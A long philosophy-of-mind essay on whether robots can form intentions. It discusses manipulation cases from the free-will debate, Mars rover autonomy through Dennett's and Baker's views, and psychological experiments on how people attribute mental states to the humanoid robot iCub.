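Buckareff thinks some devices and helpers in the chain leave agency intact. An implant that replaced damaged tissue in Plum's brain would enable him to make decisions. So would neuroscientists who had pledged to help him achieve his goals, whatever they wanted themselves, although they would share responsibility for the murder. But a machine built to impose the neuroscientists' own plan on him would destroy his agency just as their direct control would, because it would carry out their intentions.

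That explanation does not cover a machine that came together by chance. Pereboom argues that Plum would be no more responsible if such a machine had manipulated him. It could affect Plum's brain exactly as the button does, but it would not be carrying out anybody's intentions. If Plum is still an agent when the accidental machine changes his brain, we need to know why he stops being one when somebody wants the same changes.

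Pereboom also points out that people go on acting under all sorts of passing influences. News that the home team has lost can make a man more selfish for a while. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular decision. But suppose a friend who knows Plum very well tells him the score to make him refuse to lend a neighbour his ladder, and is certain it will work. Plum hears the news, sulks and refuses. The friend intended this refusal and guaranteed it, yet Plum surely refused intentionally.

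Buckareff could reply that the friend gave Plum news to respond to, whereas the neuroscientists acted directly on his brain. That is a real difference, but a person can still act intentionally after someone has interfered with his brain. Suppose somebody secretly puts a drug in a man's drink to make him aggressive, and he punches a stranger. We might blame whoever drugged him, but he still meant to throw the punch.

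Whether the deliberation is Plum's depends on what the neuroscientists do after they press the button. If they steer him from one thought to the next and suppress every merciful impulse, the deliberation looks more like theirs than his. If they only press the button once, and Plum then weighs his options, rejects the revolver as too noisy and looks for rope, it is hard to deny that he is planning a murder. Buckareff describes them as intervening after Plum has begun to make up his mind, while Pereboom has them press the button just before Plum starts to deliberate. Buckareff's verdict is much more convincing for continuous steering than for a single push.

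Even Buckareff accepts that Plum intends to kill White, and denies only that Plum formed this intention by exercising his own agency. Anyone who warned White that Plum intended to kill her would therefore be telling the truth. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a scientist whose probe gives you the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. They say that your announcement of the proof would not be a sign of your own intelligence. You could still intend to announce it, though.

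### If the operator went home

To apply these verdicts to a robot, it helps to ask what would happen if its operator went home.

Suppose a technician runs the museum's robot with a lever and a microphone. She uses it to greet a visitor and lead him towards the Egyptian gallery. When she sees on camera that a door is shut, she takes the robot round by another corridor. If she left, the robot would stop where it was. Her intentions start and guide each movement, and she greets the visitor by means of the robot much as a man might wave with an artificial arm. Nothing the visitor sees gives him a reason to suppose that the robot has intentions of its own in addition to hers.

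Now suppose the robot plans its own movements, and the technician changes only its priorities. At noon she makes it give more weight to greeting children, then goes to lunch. The robot leaves the adults at the entrance and crosses the hall towards a school party, going round a pillar on the way. The technician made children the priority, but she didn't choose the route and may not know that a school party has arrived. If the robot was capable of intentions in the morning, it still is in the afternoon, and it very likely intends to greet the children. Ziff would say that only the technician has a real intention, but her intention doesn't explain why the robot went round the pillar.

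Buckareff's argument does little to support Ziff here, because it concerns people whose decisions are interfered with as they make them. He leaves open the case in which neuroscientists program Plum in advance, and suggests that if the programming threatens anything, it is Plum's freedom. Most programmers are like those neuroscientists, since they finish their work before the robot does anything.

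Sending the operator home is an imperfect test. If Tex went home, the robot in Kowloon would stop, although the intention to go there was never his. If the Martians left, The Body would carry on, but Peacocke would still say that it had no intentions. The test shows how much of the behaviour depends on the operator's presence, but we also need to know what she was contributing and what is left in the machine without her.

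### A power that nobody uses

The museum guard, who could freeze the robot's arm but doesn't, contributes nothing to the greeting. Her button may still worry an observer, and *A Counterexample to Setiya* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a man with a similar worry. Jesse has an artificial arm that he controls by thought. Just before he has to demonstrate it to a panel, he gets an anonymous letter warning that the researchers will secretly move the arm by wireless signal. The letter is false, but Jesse doesn't know whether to believe it. Somebody throws him a ball and he catches it.

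It seems natural to say that Jesse caught the ball intentionally, since his own thoughts moved the arm in the usual way. The blog post uses the example against a theory on which nobody can act intentionally without believing that he is doing something. One reader objected that Jesse would hardly have tried to catch the ball unless he believed, at least a little, that he was moving the arm. Either way, Jesse still controlled the arm, although the letter had taken away some of his evidence that he did.

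Suppose the researchers do have a transmitter, and one of them has her finger on the switch in case Jesse fumbles. If he doesn't fumble and she never presses it, the catch is still his. Harry Frankfurt made cases of this kind famous in 1969. He imagined someone who is ready to make a man decide a certain way but never has to, because the man decides that way on his own. Philosophers still argue about what such cases show about moral responsibility, but few doubt that the man makes the decision.

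Buckareff's account agrees with this. He says the neuroscientists undermine Plum's agency by exercising their powers, and that a power nobody exercises plays no part in the process. Similarly, if a learner driver brakes at a red light, the learner has stopped the car, even if an instructor with a second brake pedal would have braked a moment later. The instructor's readiness only made the lesson safe. In the same way, the guard may be partly responsible for letting the robot greet a visitor who wanted to be left alone, but she didn't greet him.

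It is very hard to believe that a power to control someone, however complete, would destroy her agency even if nobody used it. Suppose a surgeon secretly puts a receiver into a sleeping attendant's brain. A stranger could now use it to dictate everything she thinks and does, but never uses it. The attendant gets up, goes to work and greets visitors for the same reasons as before. If the stranger's power were enough to destroy her agency, she would have lost it overnight and would get it back when the receiver's battery ran out, without any change in how she thought or acted. So if a robot under the same unused power is not an agent, there must be some other reason.

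Suppose the guard freezes the robot whenever it blocks the door, and it learns to keep clear. Her button then affects its behaviour even on days when she doesn't press it. A manager's power to dismiss an attendant affects the attendant in the same way, but the attendant still keeps clear of the door intentionally.

The ease with which people can redirect a robot may also be evidence of how it works. If every new command erases all trace of what the robot was doing, it may never keep a goal long enough to form an intention about what to do later. That would be a good reason to doubt that it has such intentions, but the doubt would rest on the robot's failure to retain goals and would be equally justified if nobody could command it.

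A visitor usually can't see whether anyone is using the controls. Suppose an operator takes over for 30 of every 100 greetings, and the robot raises its arm the same way whether or not the operator is in control. A visitor who knows only this should be 70% confident that the robot's own program chose the greeting she just received, and at most 70% confident that the robot intended it. If the museum shows her a reliable record that the operator never took over that day, she can rule out the operator, but she still needs to find out whether the program has any intentions.

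## A Mars rover and the engineers who command it

The engineers who command a Mars rover cannot take over in the middle of a turn, because the turn is finished before they hear of it. A radio signal takes 4 to 22 minutes to travel one way, according to Vandi Verma of NASA. Suppose a rover is moving at 4 centimetres per second when a rock comes into view. The picture must reach Earth and an order to stop must travel back, which takes 8 to 44 minutes even if somebody decides at once. By then the rover would have gone 19 to 106 metres.

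The engineers therefore have to plan the rover's actions in advance. They look at its pictures through 3D glasses, which can reveal the edge of a crater in ground that seems flat, and use a virtual rover to prepare the plan. They then send the plan to Mars as a computer file.

### What Earth decides and what the rover decides

Rover drivers have two options, depending on how tricky the ground is. *Mars in a Minute* (2024), a short film from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains that they can send exact commands, such as driving forward 5 metres and then turning right 90 degrees. They can also name a destination and let the rover find a way there. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could already find their own way. According to Berkich, mission control told them where to go, and they mapped the ground on site and compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes.

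As of 2026, people on Earth still choose the destinations, but machines do more of the work than they used to. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does most of its driving without step-by-step commands. In January 2026, NASA announced that an AI model had planned two of the rover's drives in December 2025, choosing waypoints that a human planner would normally choose.

Nobody on Earth has quite the role of the technician with the lever, either. In *New software, new drill target, and an existential question*, Muszynski (2021) asks who controls a Mars rover, a question she
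still found hard to answer after seven years of operating spacecraft. For example, one person sends the commands, but other people wrote them.

NASA had already given a spacecraft much more freedom in May 1999. Most spacecraft then followed detailed commands, and if an important system failed, they shut down everything inessential and waited for instructions. As MIT Technology Review (1999) reported, JPL handed control of the probe Deep Space 1 to a program called Remote Agent for 35 hours over one week. Engineers simulated several faults to test it. When the camera appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* says that the program "craftily responded", although one can use that word about a machine without believing that it has a mind.

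Suppose engineers tell a rover to go to an outcrop 40 metres to the north. A low ridge hides a rock from every picture they have. When the rover comes over the ridge, the rock appears on its map, routes to the left score better than routes to the right, and the rover turns left. Nobody on Earth knows yet that the rock exists, so it is unclear whether anybody intended the turn.

### Predicting the turn

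Dennett would say that the rover has intentions in the only sense of the word that matters. He distinguished three stances we can take to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers meant it to, as most people do when they predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given where it is and what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. An engineer who knows that the rover "wants" to reach the outcrop and "believes" that a rock is in the way can predict that it will go round the rock, without calculating how far each wheel will turn.

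Many people would accept this as a convenient way of talking. Dennett made a stronger claim in "True Believers" (1981). He argued that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a thing's behaviour in a wide range of situations, then the thing really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about it that we might have got wrong.

Dennett's main argument was about Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and foresee every movement of his fingers. But he could have placed the same order with different words or on a different telephone, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Martians who saw only particles would miss this, even though all their predictions were correct. Dennett concluded that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see.

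This doesn't make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best place, but we would learn nothing new about it. The rover is different because the engineer can predict that it will cross ground she has never seen to reach the outcrop. Dennett also expected that anything we could predict well with the stance in many situations would have complicated internal states that kept track of its surroundings. He thought these states would explain why the stance worked, but he didn't require them for having beliefs.

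Someone who knows the rover's program may not need the intentional stance, since she can predict that it will take the route with the best score. The stance is more useful for a chess computer, whose programmers cannot work out its next move by reading the program. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) credited Deep Blue, rather than its builders, with beating Garry Kasparov. The builders had wanted it to win, but they could not have found the winning moves themselves. The rover's engineers, by contrast, could easily have steered round the rock if they had known it was there.

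Dennett's theory implies that the rover has intentions, but it also implies that Block's lookup robot has them. Anyone who thinks the lookup robot has none will want to know what happened inside the rover before it turned.

### Cutting the puppet strings

Dennett was interested in that question too, although he did not think we had to answer it before attributing intentions. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* quotes his definition of control from *Elbow Room* (1984), on which A controls B if A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants it to be in. By this definition, the engineers control which outcrop the rover visits but not which side of the rock it passes, because they can't form a preference about the rock in time to act on it.

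*Elbow Room* uses a spacecraft to show how control can pass from people to a machine. While the craft is close to Earth, engineers can steer it by radio. As it travels further away, their corrections eventually arrive too late to be useful, so the engineers have to let the craft control itself. Something on board then makes the corrections they used to make, whereas if the radio broke, they would lose control without anything taking over.

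Control also differs from causation, as Dennett illustrated with ballistic trajectories in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019). Someone who throws a ball causes its flight but can't correct it after letting go. An engineer who orders a rover to drive forward 5 metres and turn right is in a similar position. The turn is her intentional action even if she is asleep when the rover makes it. But if the rover finds its own way to an outcrop, the corrections happen on Mars and depend on what its cameras detect.

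In an interview in Cashin-Garbutt (2019), *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience*, Dennett asked what engineers would have to put on board a remotely piloted military drone before they could cut the "puppet strings". To work without a driver at a joystick, a Mars rover would need to judge distances from pictures, recognise slopes that are too steep, keep track of its destination, and choose between routes. A separate program might do each job, and none would be a little driver. Dennett thought people have no little driver inside them either. If he is right, failing to find one in the rover is no reason to deny that it has intentions.

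Self-control comes in degrees. In the *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) attributes a simple form of it to bacteria, oak trees and ants. He says this form requires sensitivity to the surroundings but nothing like consciousness. However, he told Cashin-Garbutt that even a self-driving car would be "very much a slave", because a fully autonomous one could decide that it didn't want to drive people around. By that standard, the rover isn't fully autonomous, because it can choose whether to go left or right at the rock but can't decide to stop doing geology.

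### The missing millionaire

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that no improvement of this kind could make a machine an agent. Her argument is short:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, one must have a first-person perspective that cannot be reduced to a third-person one.
3. Machines do not have such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker took every intention to involve the thought "I shall do it". To show what is special about that "I", she described a New York millionaire called J. Johnson. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont, where he loses his memory and becomes a poor sheep farmer. He reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery at about the time the newspaper reports that Johnson's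 business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can hold either belief without the other, "I am wealthy" cannot just be another way of saying "J. Johnson is wealthy".

Baker claimed that there is no such difference for a computer. A program may print "I", but the word works only as a name for the machine. She imagined a computer called Q that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. It gets the third-person questions right, but answers as if it were R whenever it has to use the first person. A person can't make that mistake from the first-person perspective. For example, a woman who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest hurts.

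The example of Q shows that a machine can use a word without understanding it, but not that machines lack an equivalent of the difference between the two beliefs. If somebody stores the sentence "There is a rock two metres in front of Spirit" in Spirit's memory, the rover will drive on unless its program connects that sentence with its own map. If the same rock appears on a map that shows how far things are from the rover, Spirit will turn. A rock in front of Opportunity, which is on nearly the opposite side of the planet (Clancey 2009, *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*), will make no difference to Spirit. So even a rover can represent a fact about itself in two ways, only one of which makes it turn.

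Baker could reply that none of this amounts to self-consciousness. She pointed out that a self-defrosting refrigerator defrosts itself without thinking about itself, and a rover may likewise map nearby rocks without any thought about itself. This reply is fair, but it makes her second premise harder to accept. A driver who swerves to avoid a child on a bicycle needs to know where the child is in relation to her car, but it is hard to believe that she must also think about herself to intend to miss the child.

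If the second premise is true, the rover did not try to avoid the rock. Baker said that trying to avoid mistakes involves intending to follow some rule, and that machines can't intend anything. It doesn't follow that the engineers intended the turn. Baker discussed a similar case, in which Jake intends for Dan to go home. She said that, so far as this is an intention, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead Dan to go home, such as telling him to. In the same way, the engineers intend to send a file that will get the rover to the outcrop. On Baker's view, probably nobody intended the left turn, although it helped to bring about what the engineers wanted.

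Baker also disagreed with Dennett about what it means to attribute beliefs and desires. In a footnote, she took him to hold that we may describe any system as having them if this is convenient. She thought we couldn't understand some things, such as people, without describing them this way. We could fully understand the rover's turn in terms of maps and scores. But if scientists could one day explain a person's swerve just as completely in terms of neurons, few of us would conclude that the person had never meant to swerve.

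### A toy car and its disks

Berkich points out that Baker's stated premises don't fully support the claim in her title, that computers *can't* act. She needs to show that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, not just that today's machines do. For this she relied on her argument that no set of rules could produce such a perspective.

Berkich thinks this depends on too narrow an idea of programming. He remembers a wind-up toy car that came with a set of notched plastic disks. As a disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the car, so each disk produced a different route. If programming were always like cutting notches in a disk, a machine's program would already specify everything the machine did. The engineers would have had to cut a notch for the left turn that took the rover round the rock, which they couldn't have done without knowing about the rock.

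Berkich then imagines that the toy car can detect obstacles by echo, and that its disk cuts its own notches in response. He thinks real machines are more like this. Their sensors give them information that no programmer supplied, and some also learn by trial and error or write new programs. He says the Mars rovers came closer to fitting Davidson's causal account because they gathered information and used it to compare routes. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits that somebody would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

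In *Baker's Argument*, his course notes at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Berkich gives Baker more credit for her point about the first-person perspective. She asked whether a programmer could write one, but he thinks the important question is whether any series of simple, precise steps could produce one. Nobody knows, and he thinks we should presume for now that the answer is no. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted to build a self-conscious rover. It matters much less to whether the rover turns at the rock intentionally if, as Berkich argues, people can act intentionally without thinking of themselves as "I".

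### Borrowed purposes

Another objection is that the rover has purposes, but they belong to someone else. The Space Review, discussing a book by David Mindell, describes the rovers as extensions of their teams on Earth. Philosophers distinguish original intentions from derived ones. The engineer's intention to study the outcrop is original because it is her own, not merely a purpose someone else gave her. The rover's purpose of reaching the outcrop may be derived, like a corkscrew's purpose of opening bottles.

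*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, another set of Berkich's course notes at the same university, sets out an argument that no machine can be an agent. According to the argument, an agent needs original agency, but machines can have only derived agency because people design and program them.

The notes support this with the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist. He first rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that recognises faces and shoots anyone it doesn't know. It adds people to its list of friends when it sees Ted talking to them normally, so the postman is safe. When the postman falls ill, the robot kills his substitute. Ted should be sent to a secure hospital, but sending the robot there would be as silly as sending the strings and pulleys.

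Ted certainly deserves the blame, but something can intend an act without being to blame for it. If a man trains his dog to attack strangers, we blame him when it bites the postman, yet the dog may well have meant to bite. Dennett thought that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and he saw little sign of these in Deep Blue. He still thought that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. Nobody would punish a rover for driving into a ditch, but we can infer little from that about whether it intended to go that way.

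According to the notes, even machines that learn get their agency from whoever rewarded or punished them. But if having a teacher were enough to make someone's agency derived, very few adults would be agents. The argument needs a reason why training would make a machine's agency derived but not a child's. Adding that the machine is an artefact would only repeat the premise that people designed it.

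Dennett had a more radical reply, because he denied that human intentions were original. He imagined a woman who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her frozen body until then. She can't foresee what dangers the robot will meet, so she has to make it able to find energy, avoid enemies and revise its own plans. Dennett thought the robot stands in much the same relation to her as we do to our genes, for which we are survival machines. If a purpose is derived whenever something else's interests explain where it came from, then our purposes are derived too, and we have them nonetheless. Genes don't literally want anything, whereas the woman does. This difference shows that the robot serves someone's wishes and that we may not, but it doesn't show that the robot has no intentions.

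The engineers chose the outcrop, and the people who wrote the program wanted rovers to avoid rocks in general. Treating the rover as an extension of these people explains why it was driving north and why it didn't drive straight into the rock, but not why it went left. If there had been a steep slope on the left, it would have gone right, and nobody's plans on Earth would have been any different. On the causal theory, the best candidate for an intention to turn left is therefore the route that the rover selected on Mars, which then guided its wheels until it had passed the rock. Whether the selected route was an intention depends on whether the rover's map and scores were enough like beliefs and desires. If they weren't, it is more accurate to say that nobody intended to turn left than to attribute that intention to an engineer who had never heard of the rock.

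None of this has to do with looking human. The mimicry argument doesn't apply to the six-wheeled rover's turn, or to a museum robot's steering round pushchairs. The museum robot looks and sounds far more like a person than the rover does, but if a technician were controlling it with the lever, she would see the rock on her screen and steer round it herself.

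## The iCub robot and the people who watch it

A robot's human appearance affects what people say about it. Psychologists at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa have studied this effect with iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike appearance and cameras in its eyes. Their experiments measure what people attribute to iCub and cannot show whether iCub intends anything. But the experimenters know what produced each of its movements, so we can also ask whether the participants had good reason for what they said.

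### Watching films with iCub

In *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (2021; journal version 2022), Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a few minutes with iCub would change how people described it. Each participant answered half of a questionnaire, sat beside iCub to watch three documentaries lasting about four minutes in total, and then answered the other half.

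Marchesi and her colleagues had introduced the questionnaire in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub in an everyday scene above a slider, with a mental description of the scene at one end and a mechanical description at the other. If iCub had its hand on a cup, for example, the descriptions might be that it wanted the cup or that it had moved its hand to a stored position. Scores run from 0, for someone who always chose the mechanical end, to 100, for someone who always chose the mental end. The first 106 people to answer the questionnaire leaned towards the mechanical descriptions but also chose many mental ones.

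In the first two experiments, iCub behaved in a human-like way. It greeted the participant, introduced itself, asked her name and invited her to watch some films. It used its cameras to find her face and look her in the eye. At the climax of each film it showed sadness, awe or happiness, with sounds an actor had recorded, and at the end it said goodbye. The two experiments differed only in which items came before the films and which came after.

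In the third experiment, iCub behaved like a machine. Its cameras were off and it never made eye contact. It used a synthetic voice to describe the calibration of its joints. During the films it repeated the same head and torso movements, and it beeped where the other iCub had made emotional sounds.

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, repeated the second and third experiments in Singapore with another iCub. They compared the average scores in the two countries:

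| Country | iCub's behaviour | Before the films | After the films | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
| Italy | Mechanical | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore | Mechanical | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Scores rose after people watched with the human-like iCub and hardly changed after they watched with the mechanical one. iCub's behaviour accounted for about 7% of the variation in this change that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.07). The rise with the human-like iCub was about 0.8 standard deviations in Italy and 0.3 in Singapore, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

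After the films, the average scores were close to 50, the middle of the scale. The typical participant went from leaning towards the mechanical descriptions to being roughly undecided, which is still some way from seeing iCub as an agent. In Singapore the standard deviation also rose from about 15 to 21, so the same few minutes of film seem to have affected people quite differently.

We can't tell which part of the human-like behaviour made the difference, because the human-like iCub combined the greeting, the eye contact, the actor's voice and the emotional reactions. The Singapore result also applies only to a robot in good working order. Marchesi and colleagues excluded 20 of the 72 people who met the human-like iCub there, because its joints failed or it couldn't recognise faces behind masks.

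iCub's behaviour gave the participants little reason to attribute intentions or emotions to it. A hidden experimenter played the greetings, so the intention to greet was hers. The experimenters had also programmed each emotional reaction to occur at the climax of the film. If iCub seemed delighted at the right moment, it was because somebody had watched the film beforehand and chosen that moment, just as Ziff's programmer could choose to make a robot slump after lifting a feather.

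People may attribute more intention to iCub even when its behaviour is the same. Abubshait and colleagues (2021) had two groups do the same colour-sorting task with iCub, telling one group that they were collaborating with the robot and the other that they were working for themselves. Afterwards, the first group was more inclined to describe iCub in mental terms. The chapter *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance* suggests that sharing an experience or a goal with a robot can make it seem "like me". It may well feel that way, but sharing a goal with a robot is not evidence that it has intentions.

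### A person or a program pressing the button

Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, asked people to judge whether a person or a program was controlling iCub. Participants played a game with the robot, matching shapes and colours by pressing buttons. Sometimes a person controlled iCub's responses remotely, and sometimes a program did. The experimenters called this a nonverbal Turing test because participants had to judge from iCub's actions rather than speech.

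Ciardo and her colleagues were interested in the timing of the button presses. A person's response times vary from turn to turn, and some times are more common than others. Suppose a woman usually presses after about half a second but occasionally takes a whole second because her attention has wandered. A program that chose times at random between her fastest and her slowest would stay within her range, but its times would not bunch together as hers do.

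Ciardo explained in IO+'s *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like* that her team had created the program in the experiment by slightly varying the average human response profile. The program's response times stayed within the human range, but they were not distributed like a human's.

When a person was controlling iCub, participants recognised this more often than they would have by guessing, but they could not tell when the program was in control. So a human range of response times was enough to keep them from detecting the program. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that observers may use how much someone's timing varies as a hint of humanness.

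Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* describes the program as a trained artificial intelligence, which makes the result sound more impressive than it was. The program only had to vary a timing profile taken from people. Once programs copy human timing, observers can infer much less from it.

A wrong answer in this experiment also differs from the mistake someone might make while watching films with iCub. A participant who thought a person was controlling the robot when the program was attributed the button presses to an operator who wasn't there, but she did not have to think that iCub intended anything. In the film experiment, a hidden person really was behind the greetings, but the questions were only about iCub. The same human-like behaviour can therefore lead people to attribute intentions to a robot or to somebody behind it, and which of these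 an experiment detects depends on what participants are asked.

People may also respond to human-like behaviour without knowing what they have noticed. *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior* (2015) describes an earlier nonverbal Turing test in which participants with fewer autistic traits were more sensitive to the difference between the conditions, but weren't aware of what it was.

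### A robot that lies about dinner

Unlike these two experiments, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared what people say about a robot with what they say about a person who does the same thing. It used pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, shown as a woman to 47 university students and as a humanoid robot to another 43. Ellis mopped the floor, made a fantastic cake, burned a cake, broke a glass, got a tip from the guests, lied about having cooked the dinner, was happy to be in the kitchen, and was frustrated over cooking.

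The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated how plausibly it could be explained by, for example, Ellis's goals, Ellis's lasting character or an event that nobody could control. Their answers about the robot were very similar to the answers about the woman, and they agreed with one another almost as much about the robot as about the woman. The answers differed mainly in how plausible the students found goals and character as explanations.

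Thellman and colleagues added pictures because they worried that students who read only the captions would imagine a human. One student imagined a human even with the pictures, and the researchers excluded that student's answers.

The captions are a bigger problem because several already describe Ellis in mental terms. Nobody can lie by accident, so a student who accepts that the robot lied about dinner has accepted that it acted intentionally. Captions that call it happy or frustrated have the same problem. The results are good evidence that people who are given a mental description of a robot reason from it much as they would about a person. They are weaker evidence that people would describe the robot that way unprompted. The caption about mopping the floor is a fairer test, since a machine can mop a floor without meaning to.

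### First impressions and second thoughts

Many psychologists think that people attribute minds to things by default and then correct themselves. Nicholas Epley argues that people first treat a robot as human-like. They do this less if they know how machines differ from people and have a reason to think harder, though loneliness may slow the correction. Other researchers have proposed that people have an overactive tendency to detect agents, which would help explain belief in gods as well as in robot minds.

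In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) defend a different view, which they call selective attribution. (This Baker is the psychologist Lewis Baker, not the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker.) On this view, people often begin by sharply distinguishing living agents from machines, and attribute more to a machine only when they think about it further. Daniel Levin, one of the group, had developed the view in earlier experiments.

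In one of Levin's experiments, participants learned that an agent had selected one of two objects on a table. After the objects switched places, the participants predicted which one the agent would select next. An agent that had wanted the first object should select it again in its new place, while one that was only reaching for a position should now take the other object.

Participants made very different predictions for a human than for a robot or a desktop computer. Giving the robot a human shape, or showing it reach in a simple human-like way, did not make them treat it more like a person. They attributed more goals to it only after closely watching it make a series of choices between two objects. In a similar study, people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who answered slowly. If people attributed minds by default, those who answered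 quickly should have treated machines more like people.

Other evidence supports the view that people see humanoid robots as intentional by default. Spatola and Chaminade (2021) varied how much mental work people had to do while a humanoid robot observed them. Their first two experiments indicated that people need spare mental resources to stop seeing the robot as intentional and see it as a physical thing instead.

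The scores from the film experiment seem to fit Levin's view, since people started on the mechanical side and moved towards the middle. But people have plenty of time to correct a first impression while they read two descriptions and adjust a slider, so we can't infer their first impression from a starting score of 42. They might have seen an agent for half a second and then remembered that it was a robot.

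Perhaps neither view is true of everybody. In another experiment, Marchesi and colleagues measured people's pupil size, often taken as a sign of mental effort, during the questionnaire about iCub. Patterns in pupil size and response time predicted whether a person leaned towards mental or mechanical descriptions. The researchers think that people may differ in how much effort each way of interpreting the robot takes.

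Baker and colleagues wanted to know what makes people attribute more of a mind to a robot on reflection. They suspected cognitive dissonance, which they define as an often uncomfortable awareness that one's ideas conflict with each other or with experience. In the first of two experiments, 122 Americans wrote five to eight sentences on either why someone might believe in God or why someone might not. Since most Americans believe in God, the researchers expected the second task to produce more conflict. Participants then watched a 34-second video of an actress and a robot, in which it was unclear whether the robot was acting intentionally. Afterwards, they answered questions about the robot's mind and any conflict they had felt.

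In both experiments, people who reported more dissonance also attributed more of a mind to the robot. Baker and colleagues had predicted this, but it doesn't show that the dissonance came first. People may have felt conflicted because they found the robot surprisingly lifelike. An earlier study by Levin's group had found the opposite association. Among people who worked beside a robot in a simulated chemical accident, those who felt more dissonance attributed less intention to computers. That robot could not perceive the victims it was supposed to help with, and Baker and colleagues think its limits disappointed people. If they are right, dissonance makes people revise their opinion up or down depending on what they see the robot do.

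People's later judgments about a robot are not always better than their first ones. People who watched a robot repeatedly choose between objects were learning something relevant, because a thing that keeps choosing the same object wherever it lies has at least one feature of a thing with a goal. But feeling uncomfortable after writing about God is not a reason to change one's mind about a robot.

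### Saying that a robot wants something

All this assumes that people mean what they say about robots or indicate with a slider. Thellman and colleagues warn against this assumption. Someone watching a cartoon can understand that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks stealing his pancakes without believing that Donald Duck exists.

In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* (2025), the philosopher Edoardo Datteri asks what makes it true that a person attributes a belief to a robot. It can't be that the person says a certain sentence or ticks it in a questionnaire, since they could attribute the belief without doing either.

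Datteri lists several opinions people might hold about a robot's mind. Several visitors to the museum might all say, "The robot wants to greet me."

- A realist believes that the robot really has this desire.
- A reductionist thinks that the sentence is true because of something that isn't mental, such as a setting in the program.
- A fictionalist thinks that it is true only within a story, as it is true in the cartoon that Donald is angry.
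- An eliminativist believes that the robot has no desires at all and is only using a figure of speech.
- An agnostic has no belief either way.

An instrumentalist decides to talk as if the robot had desires because this helps her predict what it will do. Datteri treats this as a different sort of attitude because it is a decision, not a belief. People do something similar when they accept a premise for the sake of argument.

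Many researchers say that people can attribute mental states to robots without believing that those states are real. Datteri doubts this, because he thinks attributing a mental state to something involves having beliefs about it. On his view, the visitor who is only using a figure of speech has not attributed a desire to the robot. Questionnaires can still be useful, he thinks, because what people say is indirect evidence of what they believe. Koban similarly distinguishes inferring that a robot has certain mental capacities from explicitly deciding that it has a mind.

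The rise in people's scores from 42 to 54 is therefore hard to interpret. Some participants may have come to believe that iCub had thoughts, while others may only have become more willing to join in a story after the robot asked their name and seemed to enjoy a film with them. Liking the robot may matter too. In a study of a revised version of the questionnaire, *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, people with more negative attitudes to robots chose fewer mental descriptions. A friendly greeting could raise someone's score by improving her attitude, without changing what she believes about how the robot works.

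Researchers could ask participants whether they think iCub really wants anything, but Datteri points out that few have set out to study this. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke say there is no evidence that such beliefs affect how well people predict a robot's behaviour. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a good reason to check. He also thinks the beliefs matter because a visitor who believes that people really have desires but that a robot's "desires" are only settings will probably find the robot less human-like than a visitor who believes both are real.

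Some experiments measure what people do instead of relying on what they say. In one that Marchesi and colleagues repeated in Singapore, iCub turned its head towards one of two screens, and participants had to identify a letter that then appeared on either screen. iCub looked at the wrong screen half the time, so following its gaze was no help. People still answered faster when the letter appeared where it had looked. The advantage was about 14 milliseconds in Italy and 17 in Singapore if iCub had first made eye contact, compared with 5 and 11 if it had not. More recently, *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*, by Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues, connected this kind of attention with whether people treat iCub as having mental states.

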